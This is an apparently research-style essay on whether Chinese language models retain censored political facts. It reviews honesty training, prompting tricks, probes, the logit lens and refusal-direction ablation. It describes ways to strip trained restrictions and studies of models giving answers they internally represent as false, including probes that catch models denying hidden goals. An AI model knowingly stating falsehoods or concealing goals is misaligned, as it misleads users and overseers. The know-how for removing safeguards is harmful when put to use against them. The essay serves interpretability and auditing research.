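In late 2008 the Chinese authorities detained Liu Xiaobo over Charter 08, which called for democratic freedoms and was inspired by Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia. Suppose a model refuses to say what led to the detention. A researcher then trains it further on conversations about car repairs and travel insurance, asks again, and gets an answer that names both charters. Neither charter appeared in the question or the new training text, so the model must have learned about them earlier and kept that knowledge in its weights.

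The same argument works for any change that carries no information about the subject, such as switching to another language or deleting a direction from the activations. It fails if the information reaches the model some other way, or if the model could have guessed the answer.

### What makes a recovered fact convincing

A correct answer is stronger evidence that a model retains a fact when a model without the fact would rarely give the same answer. Suppose a model with the fact states it in 60% of its answers once the restriction is off, and a model without it would guess it 20% of the time, as it might for a year with five plausible candidates. One correct answer then triples the odds that the fact was retained rather than removed. If the chance of a lucky guess is 1 in 1,000, a correct answer multiplies those odds by 600. The link between Charter 08 and Charter 77 is much closer to this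 second case.

A question can contain the facts it is meant to test. For example, "Why did police beat passengers at Prince Edward station on 31 August 2019?" includes the place, the date and the beating. If a prompt merely hints that the official account is false, a model that knows nothing about the event will still criticize the government. Such guesses about a crackdown are often right, because police use force at a great many protests.

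A model may leave a fact out of one answer and include it in the next, so a tester should ask each question several times. But repetition also makes a correct guess more likely. If a model that lacks a fact would still mention it in 10% of its answers, it will do so at least once in ten answers about 65% of the time. Repeated answers to the same question also aren't independent evidence, since a model can make the same guess every time, so recovering ten different facts is much stronger evidence of knowledge than recovering one fact ten times.

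The best protection against mistaking guesses for knowledge is a control model that lacks the facts and gets the same treatment. The share of facts it "recovers" is the guessing rate. Nobody outside the developers is likely to have such a model at commercial scale, but a tester can use easier substitutes, such as asking the restricted model about events after its training data ends, or marking its answers about one protest against the fact list for another. Points scored in either test can't come from knowledge of the event on the list.

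### Honesty training on unrelated subjects

Casademunt and colleagues ran such a test on Chinese models in March 2026. They had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and Xinjiang, and had Qwen3-32B answer each question five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers out of the 960, used ten to tune their methods, and tested on the other 90. A refusal scored halfway between a false answer and a true one, so the selection favoured questions the model answered falsely over questions it always refused.

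To get the facts, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without these restrictions. Another model split the answers into single claims. The researchers dropped duplicates, had Gemini 3 Flash check the rest, and kept a claim only if it had appeared at least three times. That left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question.

Some of these facts are much better evidence than others. The inspiration for Charter 08 is better evidence than the fact that large protests were under way in Hong Kong in 2019, because the question testing the second fact already mentions an incident in the Hong Kong metro in August 2019.

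The main tests used two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which also handles images and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each model answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash marked each fact as mentioned, missing or contradicted, and a fact counted as recovered if the ten answers mentioned it more often than they contradicted it. This rule is strict about years and names, where a wrong guess contradicts the right answer, but lenient about lists. For example, if a model names candles once among the symbols of remembrance for Tiananmen, that fact counts as recovered, although candles would be a fair guess for almost any vigil.

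For the honesty training, the researchers used conversations in which an assistant answers a question, sometimes deceptively because its instructions tell it to. The user then asks whether that answer was honest and unbiased, and the assistant replies truthfully. The researchers trained the model only on this last reply. In one related dataset, a mechanic tells a driver not to worry about grinding brakes. Qwen3-32B generated the training text, none of which concerned the censored subjects, so the facts couldn't have come from a Western model.

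After this training, the share of facts recovered from the smaller model rose from 26% to 73%, and the share it contradicted fell from 44% to 20%. A single answer mentioned 52% of the facts on average, up from 14%.

The researchers also tried prompting methods that change the setting of the question without supplying any of the facts on the list. For instance, they placed the question after unrelated exchanges or outside the usual chat layout. They applied the two most effective methods to three much larger models, which they did not retrain because of their size. The last two columns of the table show what happened to the remaining facts under whichever method recovered the most.

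| Model | Recovered, ordinary questions | Recovered, best prompting | Recovered, honesty training | Still contradicted | Never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5% | 60.9% | 73.2% | 20.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 85.9% | 77.3% | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 92.0% | not tested | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | not tested | 2.2% | 6.1% |
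| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | not tested | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (source of the facts) | 97.8% | not tested | not tested | 0.8% | 1.4% |

I find no plausible way for knowledge removal to produce these numbers.

Guessing may explain part of the gain, because a model that has become more critical of Beijing will guess the easy facts correctly. But it can't explain a rise of 47 percentage points on a list of more than 1,500 facts, many of them names, dates and specific events. One of the prompting methods includes a hint that the official account is biased, which makes critical guesses more likely, but honesty training includes no such hint and recovered more facts from the smaller model. The study had no control model that lacked the facts, so we don't know exactly how much guessing contributed.

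The rise in truthfulness may not depend on training for honesty. When the researchers trained the models on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers, truthfulness on the ten tuning questions also rose. When they kept Alpaca's questions but used answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2, the gain disappeared. The main text reports a drop in honesty scores, while the appendix reports a result close to the starting point. Ordinary retraining may weaken the restriction, or Alpaca's original answers may have moved the models towards the habits of a less restricted assistant. Both explanations are compatible with the models having kept the facts, since general chat data would be a poor source of facts about Falun Gong.

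No method removed all the falsehoods. Even after honesty training, the smaller model's answers averaged 40 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness, up from 17, while GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 94. Removing the smaller model's refusal direction cut its refusal rate from 18% to less than 1%, but the share of its answers containing a contradicted fact rose from 45% to 58%.

Casademunt and colleagues also showed the models their own earlier answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether they were accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its untruthful answers and 8% of its truthful ones as inaccurate. The smaller model flagged 96% and 29%. Probes trained on unrelated data also distinguished untruthful answers from truthful ones, though less accurately for the larger model. These results are weaker evidence than a recovered name or date, because official-line answers have a recognisable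 style, and a model could learn to flag that style without containing the facts.

### Why R1-1776 can't settle the question

A correct answer from Perplexity's R1-1776 doesn't by itself show that the facts were still in DeepSeek's model, because Perplexity removed the restrictions by training on the sensitive subjects themselves. If R1-1776 gives a correct account of Tiananmen, the account may have been in DeepSeek's weights from the start, or Perplexity's training may have taught it.

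That matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what DeepSeek's model had learned, though not to someone who just wants a franker model. R1-1776 could still provide evidence if Perplexity's training text were available to search. A tester could then pick facts that don't appear in the text and see whether the model states them. Rager and colleagues found that refusals returned in an 8-bit copy of the model, which shows that some of the restriction survived the retraining but not where the facts came from.

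Casademunt and colleagues built a control dataset with the same problem. It has 1,800 questions on 30 censored topics, with answers from GPT-4.1-mini. That model also supplied the facts for the test, so a model trained on these answers could score well by learning the facts it would be tested on. Their honesty data avoids this problem because it contains no information about China.

### Base models, languages and written reasoning

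Besides changing the chat model through honesty training, a tester can give the base model documents to continue, if the developer has released that model. Comparing the base and chat models is useful for a model like Qwen3.5-9B, whose Chinese answers got the maximum score for following the official line in Frank's tests. Its ordinary answers therefore don't show what it learned.

If the base model correctly completes a passage about Charter 08, that is only indirect evidence that the chat model knows the facts, because it could have lost them in later training. The next step is to give the chat model the same unfinished passage. A correct completion shows that it has kept the facts. If both models fail, the tester should try the passage on other models of similar size, in case it is too hard for models of that size.

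A base model continues whatever kind of document the prompt resembles, so it will finish a passage that reads like a state newspaper the way a state newspaper would. A tester should therefore write several openings in different styles, none of which contains the answer, and use the same ones for both models.

Asking the same question in another language can test whether the facts are still there without a second model. Zhipu's GLM-Z1-9B, one of the nine models in Frank's study, answers questions in English that it refuses in Chinese. If an English answer contains specific, correct facts, the model's weights must contain them too. Frank says the routing from subject to response depends on language, which is consistent with post-training having applied the restriction more heavily in Chinese.

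The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because a fact may have appeared only in the model's English training text and be hard for it to recall in Chinese, even without a restriction. GLM-Z1's refusals make this explanation less of a concern, since a model that merely can't recall something usually gives a wrong answer or responds "I don't know." For most models, switching languages is also a weak test. Pan and Xu found that the language of the question made less difference than the model's country of origin, so a Chinese model that withholds a fact in Chinese may well withhold it in English too.

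Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, so information missing from the answer may still appear there. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* audited DeepSeek-R1 through the developer's interface in February and March 2025. It asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China, and on 20 topics unrelated to China for comparison. Twelve of the sensitive topics got an error message or an empty reply. For another 72, about 11%, words from the topic appeared in the reasoning but none of them appeared in the answer. This never happened with the comparison topics.

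These figures show that something changes between the reasoning and the answer. They are weak evidence that the model knows the facts, because the words being counted came from the question. If the topic is a factory strike, for example, the reasoning can repeat "factory" and "strike" without containing any information about the strike.

In a second comparison, the audit's researchers gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated what V3 wrote as the answer R1 should have given. They then looked for words that R1's real answers used less often than V3's. Among other things, R1 left out references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation. However, some of the missing material may have come from V3 rather than R1's reasoning, and the researchers again counted words without checking whether any claim was true.

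A stronger version would check the reasoning against a list of verified facts, as Casademunt and colleagues did with answers. A fact that appears in the reasoning but not in the question would be as good evidence of knowledge as one in the answer. However, the method would miss many of the most restricted subjects if other models skip their reasoning when they refuse, as DeepSeek-R1-70B usually does. Switching reasoning on also doesn't reliably recover more facts. In tests by Casademunt and colleagues, the share recovered went from 69% to 74% for Qwen3-32B and from 26% to 22% for the smaller model, which is within the margin of error.

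Written reasoning can also reveal a policy without revealing any facts. In China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), a Qwen3 model's reasoning included instructions to itself to keep the answer positive, focus on China's achievements and avoid criticism. The article cites this in reply to the suggestion that such models simply have too little data. The instructions are good evidence of a trained restriction, but a model can follow them even if it contains no facts about the subject, so they don't show that it was withholding any.

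### The case for missing or slanted knowledge

Some of what looks like a restriction may come from the training text. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers train models on, for 326 websites known to follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media. They found pages from 325. Without careful filtering, training data taken from that archive includes a lot of official prose.

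To see whether this affects the answers, they tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, whose developers don't have to follow Chinese rules. They asked each model to "tell me about" a subject in both simplified and traditional characters, keeping the words and grammar the same. The subjects included 582 keywords censored on the Chinese internet, 500 political prisoners and, as a control, 491 ordinary nouns. They ran each prompt ten times.

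The researchers then scored the replies with a classifier they had trained to distinguish Baidu Baike, a censored online encyclopedia, from Chinese Wikipedia. On news articles outside its training data, the classifier correctly distinguished Chinese state media from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* 91% of the time. Replies from GPT-4o, both Gemini models and Llama 3.2 looked more like censored text in simplified characters than in traditional ones. Llama also showed a significant difference on the ordinary nouns, so its result may reflect some other difference between the two scripts. For the two Claude models, the classifier labeled almost none of the simplified replies as censored but a substantial share of the traditional ones.

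The evidence for a slant is therefore mixed, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove its cause without knowing the training data. They cite earlier work with cleaner causal evidence. Yang and Roberts trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in older language software, separately on Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia. The two sets associated very different adjectives with concepts that the Communist Party censors. The *Nature* study of state media mentioned earlier also suggests that training data can cause a slant.

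So a model can give an official-sounding answer without anyone having trained it to hide something. Slanted training text is a serious alternative to deliberate restriction as an explanation of tone and emphasis, but it is a much weaker argument that the facts are gone. When Ahmed and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, one reply mentioned "tense relations" between Uyghurs and Han people. The reply in traditional characters described mass camps, forced Chinese lessons and international condemnation. If both replies came from the same weights, those weights contained the information about the camps in both cases, and the choice of script affected whether it appeared in the reply.

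The argument that models lack knowledge, rather than suppress it, remains strongest for obscure local events. Casademunt and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ask about the most iconic and widely recognised aspects of each subject, so recovering 92% of the facts from DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence that it knows the details of a provincial strike. A retention test would be more likely to detect missing knowledge if it used cases like the 500 prisoners whom Ahmed and colleagues drew from a database kept by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China.

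### What the unrecovered facts show

Across ten answers to ordinary questions, DeepSeek-R1-0528 never mentioned 49% of the facts. That figure fell to 4% in a different setting that gave the model no new information. A tester who used only ordinary questions could therefore have wrongly concluded that the model lacked about half of the facts, when almost all of the apparent gap came from how it was asked.

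Results from the smaller Qwen model show why testers should use more than one method. Instructing it to provide complete and accurate information recovered 27% of the facts, about the same as asking normally. One of the prompting methods recovered only 18%, steering the model towards truthfulness recovered about 40%, and honesty training recovered 73%. Subject to the allowance for guessing, each figure is a lower limit on what the model had kept, and even the highest is unlikely to be the true total. One method may also recover facts that another misses, so a tester should combine the results from all methods before counting a fact as unrecovered.

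Capacity is harder to rule out. Small models remember fewer facts than large ones, and Casademunt and colleagues mention lower general ability and a stronger restriction as possible reasons for the smaller model's results. They chose GPT-4.1-mini for its similar capabilities, but its 98% isn't a fair ceiling because the list of facts came from its own earlier answers. A better comparison would be an unrestricted model of about the same size, trained by someone else and scored on the same list. If it scored 80%, the restricted model's 73% would leave a gap of only seven percentage points to explain.

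Facts that a model keeps contradicting should be treated separately from those it never mentions. After honesty training, the smaller model contradicted 20% of the facts and never mentioned 7%. A model may keep answering falsely because the restriction is still working, because it learned the official version more thoroughly than the documented one, or because it is guessing at a fact it doesn't know. Random guessing is the best explanation if ten answers give ten different dates, but it is unlikely if all ten give the same official claim.

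When no method has recovered a fact, the most useful further evidence comes from testing the model on equally obscure subjects that carry no political risk. Suppose a model can name the organisers of a little-known strike in South Korea but not those of an equally little-known strike in Guangdong, whatever the language or form of the question, and its base model can't either. Poor memory in general no longer explains the difference. Either the developer filtered the training data or state censorship had already removed the information from the web, and there is no way to determine which by testing the model.

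## Reading intermediate layers with probes and the logit lens

Suppose a Chinese model won't name the organisers of a strike in any language, even after honesty training. Its replies can't show whether it knows the names, but its activations might, and a tester who has the weights can record them at every layer. The two usual ways to read activations are the linear probe, a small classifier that the tester trains on them, and the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to them.

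### How a linear probe works

Frank trained probes to tell politically sensitive questions from neutral ones. He ran 48 questions through each model, 24 on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 24 matched controls, and saved the residual stream at the last token of each question. In Qwen3-8B, this gives a vector of 4,096 numbers per question at each layer. At each layer, the 48 vectors form the rows of a table X. A list y holds a 1 for each sensitive question and a 0 for each control.

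The probe is a list of weights, w, with one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers. To score a question, it multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. A score above one half counts as "sensitive". Ridge regression, the method Frank used, chooses the w that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term measures how far the scores are from the labels, and the second penalises large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the formula for the weights:

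w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here I is the identity matrix and λ, which Frank fixed at 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is necessary because XᵀX has 4,096 rows and columns but comes from only 48 questions, so it has no inverse. Without the penalty, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the labels equally well. The penalty selects a set with small weights.

### Why a perfect score can mean nothing

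Frank's probes classified all 48 questions correctly in all nine models, at every layer he tested. Probes trained on Qwen3-8B to separate food from technology, science from history, or geography from music also scored 100% at all 12 layers tested, with only 16 prompts per pair, so perfect accuracy doesn't prove that a model has a dedicated detector for political subjects.

He then shuffled the labels on the political questions, so that "sensitive" no longer meant anything, and retrained the probe. Over 200 shuffles, it still reached 100% accuracy from layer 3 onwards.

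A straight line can divide three points in a plane into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. In the same way, 47 dimensions are enough to divide 48 points into any two groups, and Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096. A linear probe can therefore learn practically any of the roughly 32 trillion ways to split 48 questions into two groups of 24, so its accuracy on the questions it was trained on is not evidence about the model.

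### Holding out a whole topic

The solution is to test the probe on questions it hasn't seen. Frank's 48 questions cover six topics: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Party, Hong Kong, and COVID. He trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each topic in turn. A probe that had only learned to recognise words like "Tiananmen" would fail on the questions about Tibet.

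| Model | Average accuracy on the held-out topic | Weakest topic | Errors in 48 questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | none | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | none | 0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 100% | none | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | Tiananmen, 94% | 1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | Tiananmen, 94% | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9% | Xinjiang, 88% | 1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | Tiananmen, 81% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 93.8% | Xinjiang, 75% | 3 or 4 |

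The last column is calculated from the percentages. The paper's list of topic sizes adds up to only 24 questions, but the scores fit sizes twice as large. For instance, a score of 94% on Tiananmen is 15 right out of 16. In question counts, the differences between models are tiny. Frank suggests that training for reasoning sharpened the encoding in GLM-Z1 compared with GLM-4, but the evidence is only four questions.

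The percentages are also somewhat inflated, because Frank picked the best layer for each model after seeing the results. He checked this by averaging over a fixed band of layers, from 40% to 75% of the model's depth. Six models stayed within six percentage points of their best score, but Phi-4-mini fell to 83.3% and GLM-4 to 78.8%.

Probes trained on shuffled labels do no better than chance on new questions. Frank tested this with a different split, which mixed the topics across six groups instead of holding one out. These probes scored about 50%, while probes trained on the true labels scored between 73% and 100% across eight models. So the models represent something that the sensitive questions share.

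The sensitive topics may have only China in common. The controls were about subjects unconnected with the Chinese Communist Party, so a probe that had learned to detect questions about China would pass on every held-out topic. Adding harmless questions about China to the controls, such as questions on its railways or cooking, would test for this. If the probe still picked out the sensitive questions, it would be detecting more than a connection to China.

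### Sensitivity, falsehood and facts

Even a well-tested probe may detect something unrelated to whether the model still has the facts. It may detect that the subject is sensitive, that a statement is false, or which fact answers the question, and only the last bears directly on whether knowledge was removed.

A sensitivity probe shows only that the model recognises the subject, not that the model has a restriction. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99.0% in the table, and Frank reports high probe accuracy for Yi-1.5-9B, which refused none of the sensitive questions in English.

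Detecting a falsehood takes more knowledge. Casademunt and colleagues trained truth probes on 306 pairs of short conversations unrelated to Chinese politics. In both conversations of one pair, the assistant says that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, but the user has asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. Because the assistant's words are identical, the probe has to distinguish the conversations by some internal difference between honest and deceptive answering.

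The researchers then applied the probes to the models' own answers about censored subjects, reading layer 47 in Qwen3-32B and layer 20 in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The probes separated truthful from untruthful answers in both models. In the smaller model, they did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own answers, but in the larger model they did worse.

When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, both models did surprisingly well at telling truthful answers from untruthful ones, with accuracy close to that of GPT-4.1-mini. Asking a model directly whether its last response contained inaccurate statements was less reliable. The larger model reported more errors it hadn't made, and the smaller one reported errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. A tester who used only the direct question might have concluded that the smaller model couldn't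 tell its true answers from its false ones.

These tests were easier than real use would be. The researchers left out partly right answers, on which their measures of truthfulness disagreed. They also chose the wording of the probe's training instructions based on how well the probe performed on three evaluation sets, one of which contained answers to ten censored questions. A judge or probe may also have been reacting to the recognisable style of official-line answers.

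Work on a different kind of lie suggests that probes can do more than recognise a style. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled for knowing falsehoods. They then compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, although one had been trained to have it. When the visible text was matched, a probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The paper also reports that its probes detect lies that open-weight models tell about politically sensitive subjects when pressured.

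These results are reasonable evidence that censored models often represent their official-line answers as false, which counts against the idea that they have learned only the official account. This does not show that they have learned the documented facts. A model could represent "nobody was detained in Xinjiang" as false without being able to name a single camp.

### A probe for the missing fact

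A probe can show whether a model has retained a fact only if it predicts the answer itself. Ahmed and colleagues took the names of 500 political prisoners from an American congressional database. Suppose, for example, a tester wants to know whether a model has retained the year each prisoner was detained. The tester sorts the years into five periods of equal size, gives the model sentences that each contain a prisoner's name but no date, saves the activations at the end of each name, and trains a probe to predict the period from them.

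The prisoners used for testing must not appear in the training set. Otherwise the probe could memorise which name goes with which period, and the fact would be in the probe instead of the model. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) provide a template in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, which studies a non-political task, counting the letters in a word. They trained probes to read the count from the activations and tested them only on words absent from the training set.

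With 400 prisoners for training and 100 for testing, guessing would get 20% right, give or take about 4 percentage points. A score of 35% would be hard to explain by chance.

The probe's 35% score could still come from the names. Given names go in and out of fashion, so a name gives some evidence of a person's age and therefore of when the police might have detained them. One control is to train a probe on a copy of the model with random weights, which has read no text. If that probe also scores 35%, the information was in the spelling. This control doesn't rule out every effect of the names, because a trained model may have learned what sort of person has what sort of name. Adding invented names of the same kinds would show how much the model can infer from a name without knowing anything about the person.

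A stricter version trains the probe only on people whose cases carry no restriction, such as activists detained in other countries, so that it can't learn anything about the restricted cases, and then tests it on the Chinese prisoners. The test should also include foreign activists who weren't in the training data and are as obscure as the Chinese prisoners. If the probe can date the foreign activists' detentions but not the Chinese prisoners', that would be real but inconclusive evidence of missing knowledge. The model may store the restricted dates in a different form, or retrieve them only when the question asks for a date. Running the same probe on the base model would help, because a high score there and a chance-level score in the chat model would point to an effect of post-training.

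Nobody appears to have published this test for politically restricted facts. Frank's probes detect sensitivity, and those of Casademunt and colleagues and of Hollinsworth and colleagues detect falsehood. The gap is surprising because the test requires only existing methods, a list of obscure facts and access to the weights.

### What the logit lens shows

The logit lens doesn't need any training. At the end of a normal run, the model rescales the residual stream and compares it with each word in its vocabulary to produce the scores. The lens does the same thing at an earlier layer. If h is the stream after some layer, and U(w) is the column of the final matrix that belongs to the word w, then:

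score of w at that layer = rescaled h · U(w)

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Repeating this at every layer shows how the prediction develops, and the result at the last layer is the model's actual output.

Under late gating, the probability of the correct word should rise through the middle layers and fall near the end. In the invented example about Tiananmen, the logit lens would show a probability of 94% for "1989" just before the late write and 0.7% after it.

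A word's probability can fall because its own score dropped or because another word's score rose, since the probabilities have to add up to 100%. The late write in the example lowered the score for "1989" by 4 and raised the score for "Sorry" by 4. Raising "Sorry" by 8 and leaving "1989" unchanged would produce the same 0.7%. Comparing the score for "1989" with the scores for the wrong years distinguishes the two cases. Its lead over them shrinks from 6 to 2 in the original example, but stays at 6 if only the score for "Sorry" changed. A tester should therefore record the scores of the correct word, its wrong rivals and the refusal words at each layer, as well as the probabilities.

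The prompt also has to be worded so that the answer comes next. Even an unrestricted model rarely starts its reply to a question about Tiananmen with a year, so the lens may show no trace of "1989" at the start of the reply in a model that has learned the date. An unfinished sentence that stops just before the year solves this, but it may also bypass the restriction. A correct completion shows that the model has the fact, but there is then no suppression for the lens to detect.

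The lens is least reliable in the early and middle layers, which matter most for this question. The output layer was trained to read the final stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that earlier layers may organise the same information quite differently. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which used the lens to study how models choose between scripts, looked only at the last ten layers for a similar reason. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that information a model uses later may never appear as a top word. If the lens never shows the correct word, that is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

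The tuned lens corrects some of this mismatch. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes training a small translator for each layer to adjust the stream before the output layer decodes it. The translators learn to match the model's final predictions on general text. For restricted subjects, the choice of training text matters because a translator trained on censored questions could learn to turn early signs of sensitivity into "Sorry". The lens would then show a refusal at layers where the model hadn't yet produced one.

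### Correct answers that disappear late

Research on other subjects has found the rise and fall that late gating predicts. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a 28-layer model that was told not to use a certain word. Up to layer 21, the word's probability was close to zero. When the model went on to avoid the word, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell. When the model used the word anyway, the probability kept rising. Without the instruction, the word's probability rose almost identically in both groups of prompts, so the late difference seems to come from the instruction and not the prompts themselves.

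That model was following an order in its prompt, whereas a political restriction comes from training. The letter-counting study by Datta and colleagues involved no such order. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions like how many times "p" occurs in "apple". The models did little better than chance at choosing between one, two and three, even though probes could recover information about the letters from the early and middle layers. The researchers traced the errors mostly to the MLP blocks in the last two layers, which lowered the score of the correct number in favour of a more common answer.

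So a network can compute an answer and then suppress it just before the output. But Datta and colleagues found the same pattern in base models, which no one had trained to refuse anything. A tester who sees the correct answer to a political question drop in the last layers of a chat model should next check whether it also drops in the base model. A drop in both would suggest that the cause is the original training text or the way the network handles rare answers, rather than a restriction added afterwards.

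### Chinese refusal words in Qwen3.5-9B

The logit lens showed a different pattern in Qwen3.5-9B, the Alibaba model that gave only official-line answers in Frank's Chinese tests. At about layer 24, the leading words were Chinese and belonged to a refusal. By the last layer, they had become English. The lens therefore showed a refusal already taking shape at about layer 24, rather than a correct answer rising and then falling.

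Blocking Chinese words left the English refusal unchanged, but this doesn't rule out that the model forms its refusal in Chinese and then translates it. A ban on words normally acts on the final scores, where the English refusal words were already in the lead, so such a ban would be expected to have no effect. The Chinese words at layer 24 were only the lens's reading of a vector, and removing words from the final vocabulary doesn't alter that vector. Testing whether the refusal depends on it requires changing the activations at layer 24, which is what steering and patching do.

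The result fits mid-depth routing better than late gating, because the refusal can be read well before the output. How well it fits depends on how far through the model layer 24 is. Frank's list of models gives Qwen3.5-9B only 16 layers, which can't be right, because the same paper places its best probe for that model at layer 24. The finding also doesn't show whether the facts were present in the model, since a refusal can score highest whether the correct answer ranks lower or is missing altogether.

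### The nearest political evidence

None of the work on late suppression described above concerns political subjects. The closest study that does is *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, in which Sanchez (2026) argues that Qwen3 models retain political facts in their activations but give them low probability. He wrote 31 true statements about subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang, each with false alternatives modelled on the official line. Qwen3-8B-Base preferred the true statement in 14 of the 31 cases, including 8 of the 9 he classed as neutral but only 1 of the 5 he classed as provocative.

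Sanchez takes this as a sign that the model has the knowledge and suppresses it when the framing becomes more hostile. But the statements at different levels are about different facts. The neutral one on Tiananmen is about troops confronting protesters in 1989, and the provocative one is about censorship of the subject today, so a model could know the first and not the second. The preference for official versions also appeared in a base model, before the later training that usually installs a restriction. This preference therefore looks more like the result of learning a false account alongside the true one than like suppression.

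He then trained a small add-on (an adapter) to correct the final activations just before the model turns them into scores. The adapter learned all 15 statements used to train it. On the 16 it hadn't seen, the model preferred the true version in 11% to 39% of cases on average, depending on the model's size and the type of adapter, compared with 6.5% without it. If training on some facts makes the model prefer the true versions of others, the final activations must carry some information that separates true versions from false ones, though that information could be only whether the phrasing sounds official.

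The baseline makes even this hard to accept. Qwen3-8B-Base preferred 45% of the true statements when run normally, but only 6.5% in the adapter test before correction. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from how the test calculated the scores. With the adapter, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 11% or 22.5% on unseen statements, both lower than its score in an ordinary run without the adapter.

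Sanchez also read only the final layer, so his results couldn't have shown a correct answer becoming more likely in earlier layers and then less likely in later ones. Showing this for a restricted fact would require a model that gets the fact wrong or refuses to answer, a sentence that stops just before the answer, and a comparison with the base model at every layer.

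## Finding the depth at which the restriction is decided

The logit lens detected a refusal at about layer 24 of Qwen3.5-9B, but computation several layers earlier may have determined it. To find out, a tester has to change the activations at one layer, let the rest of the model run as usual, and see whether the answer changes. Repeating this at each layer gives a depth curve, which shows how much of the restriction each intervention removes.

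### Extracting a direction and removing it

The method starts with two sets of questions, such as sensitive questions and their matched controls. As with a probe, the tester saves the residual stream at the last token of each question, here after the layer under study. Averaging each set separately and subtracting one average from the other gives the direction:

d = average of the sensitive activations − average of the neutral activations

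Dividing d by its length gives a vector v of length 1. Each layer needs its own v, because layers may represent the same thing differently.

For any activation h, the dot product h · v measures how much of h lies along the direction. Ablation subtracts that part:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Steering adds a chosen amount c of the direction instead:

h′ = h + cv

Suppose each activation has only three numbers, and the average is (5, 1, 2) for the sensitive questions and (2, −3, 2) for the neutral ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A new question with the activation (4, 2, 1) has a component of 4 along v. Ablation changes the activation to (1.6, −1.2, 1), whose component along v is 0.

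Ablation sets the component to 0, which in this example is between the average for neutral questions (−1.2) and the average for sensitive ones (3.8). A tester who wants to imitate a neutral question should set the component to −1.2 instead.

Ablating the direction tests whether refusal depends on it. Adding the direction to the model's activations on harmless questions tests whether it is enough to cause a refusal, and a careful study does both.

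The political studies build on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024), which compared prompts that models refused with prompts they answered and found that removing a single direction disabled refusals. That paper concerned harmful requests, so it left open whether political restrictions work the same way.

The choice of question sets affects what the direction contains. Frank contrasted sensitive subjects with other subjects, so his direction may contain anything that distinguishes a question about Tiananmen, including its subject. Removing the direction could therefore remove information about the subject along with the restriction, which may be why Qwen3-8B invented history when this was done. Contrasting refused questions with answered questions on the same subjects avoids this problem, but it only works for a model that refuses some of those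 questions and answers others.

Small question sets also give unreliable directions. Frank first used 8 pairs of prompts to estimate Yi-1.5-9B's direction for refusing harmful requests, and its cosine with the political direction was 0.83, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. With 120 pairs, the cosine fell to 0.06. He recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons, but his political directions come from only 24. When he redrew those 24 pairs at random, the direction barely changed in Qwen3-8B from layer 12 onwards (cosine above 0.95), but it changed a lot in GLM-4 and Phi-4-mini (cosines between 0.55 and 0.83).

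Directions don't carry over between models either. Qwen3-8B's political direction had a cosine of 0.004 with GLM-4's, no closer than two random directions would be. Removing Qwen3-8B's direction from GLM-4 reduced refusals from 5 to 4 out of 48.

### Controls of equal size

Any large enough change to the activations can disturb an answer, so the tester should repeat the intervention with random directions and with directions for an unrelated property, such as formality.

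These controls have to change the activations by as much as the political intervention does. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the activation's length (64 is the square root of 4,096). Removing that component changes almost nothing, so the refusals would be expected to stay. In steering, the tester can use the same c for every direction. In ablation, the tester has to measure how far the political intervention moved the activation and move it equally far along the control direction.

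Frank tested sentiment, formality and random directions at six layers in each of five models. His formula removes a multiple of the activation's component along each direction, so the size of the change can differ between directions. The sentiment and formality directions are therefore more informative controls than the random ones.

### Where a refusal is easiest to read

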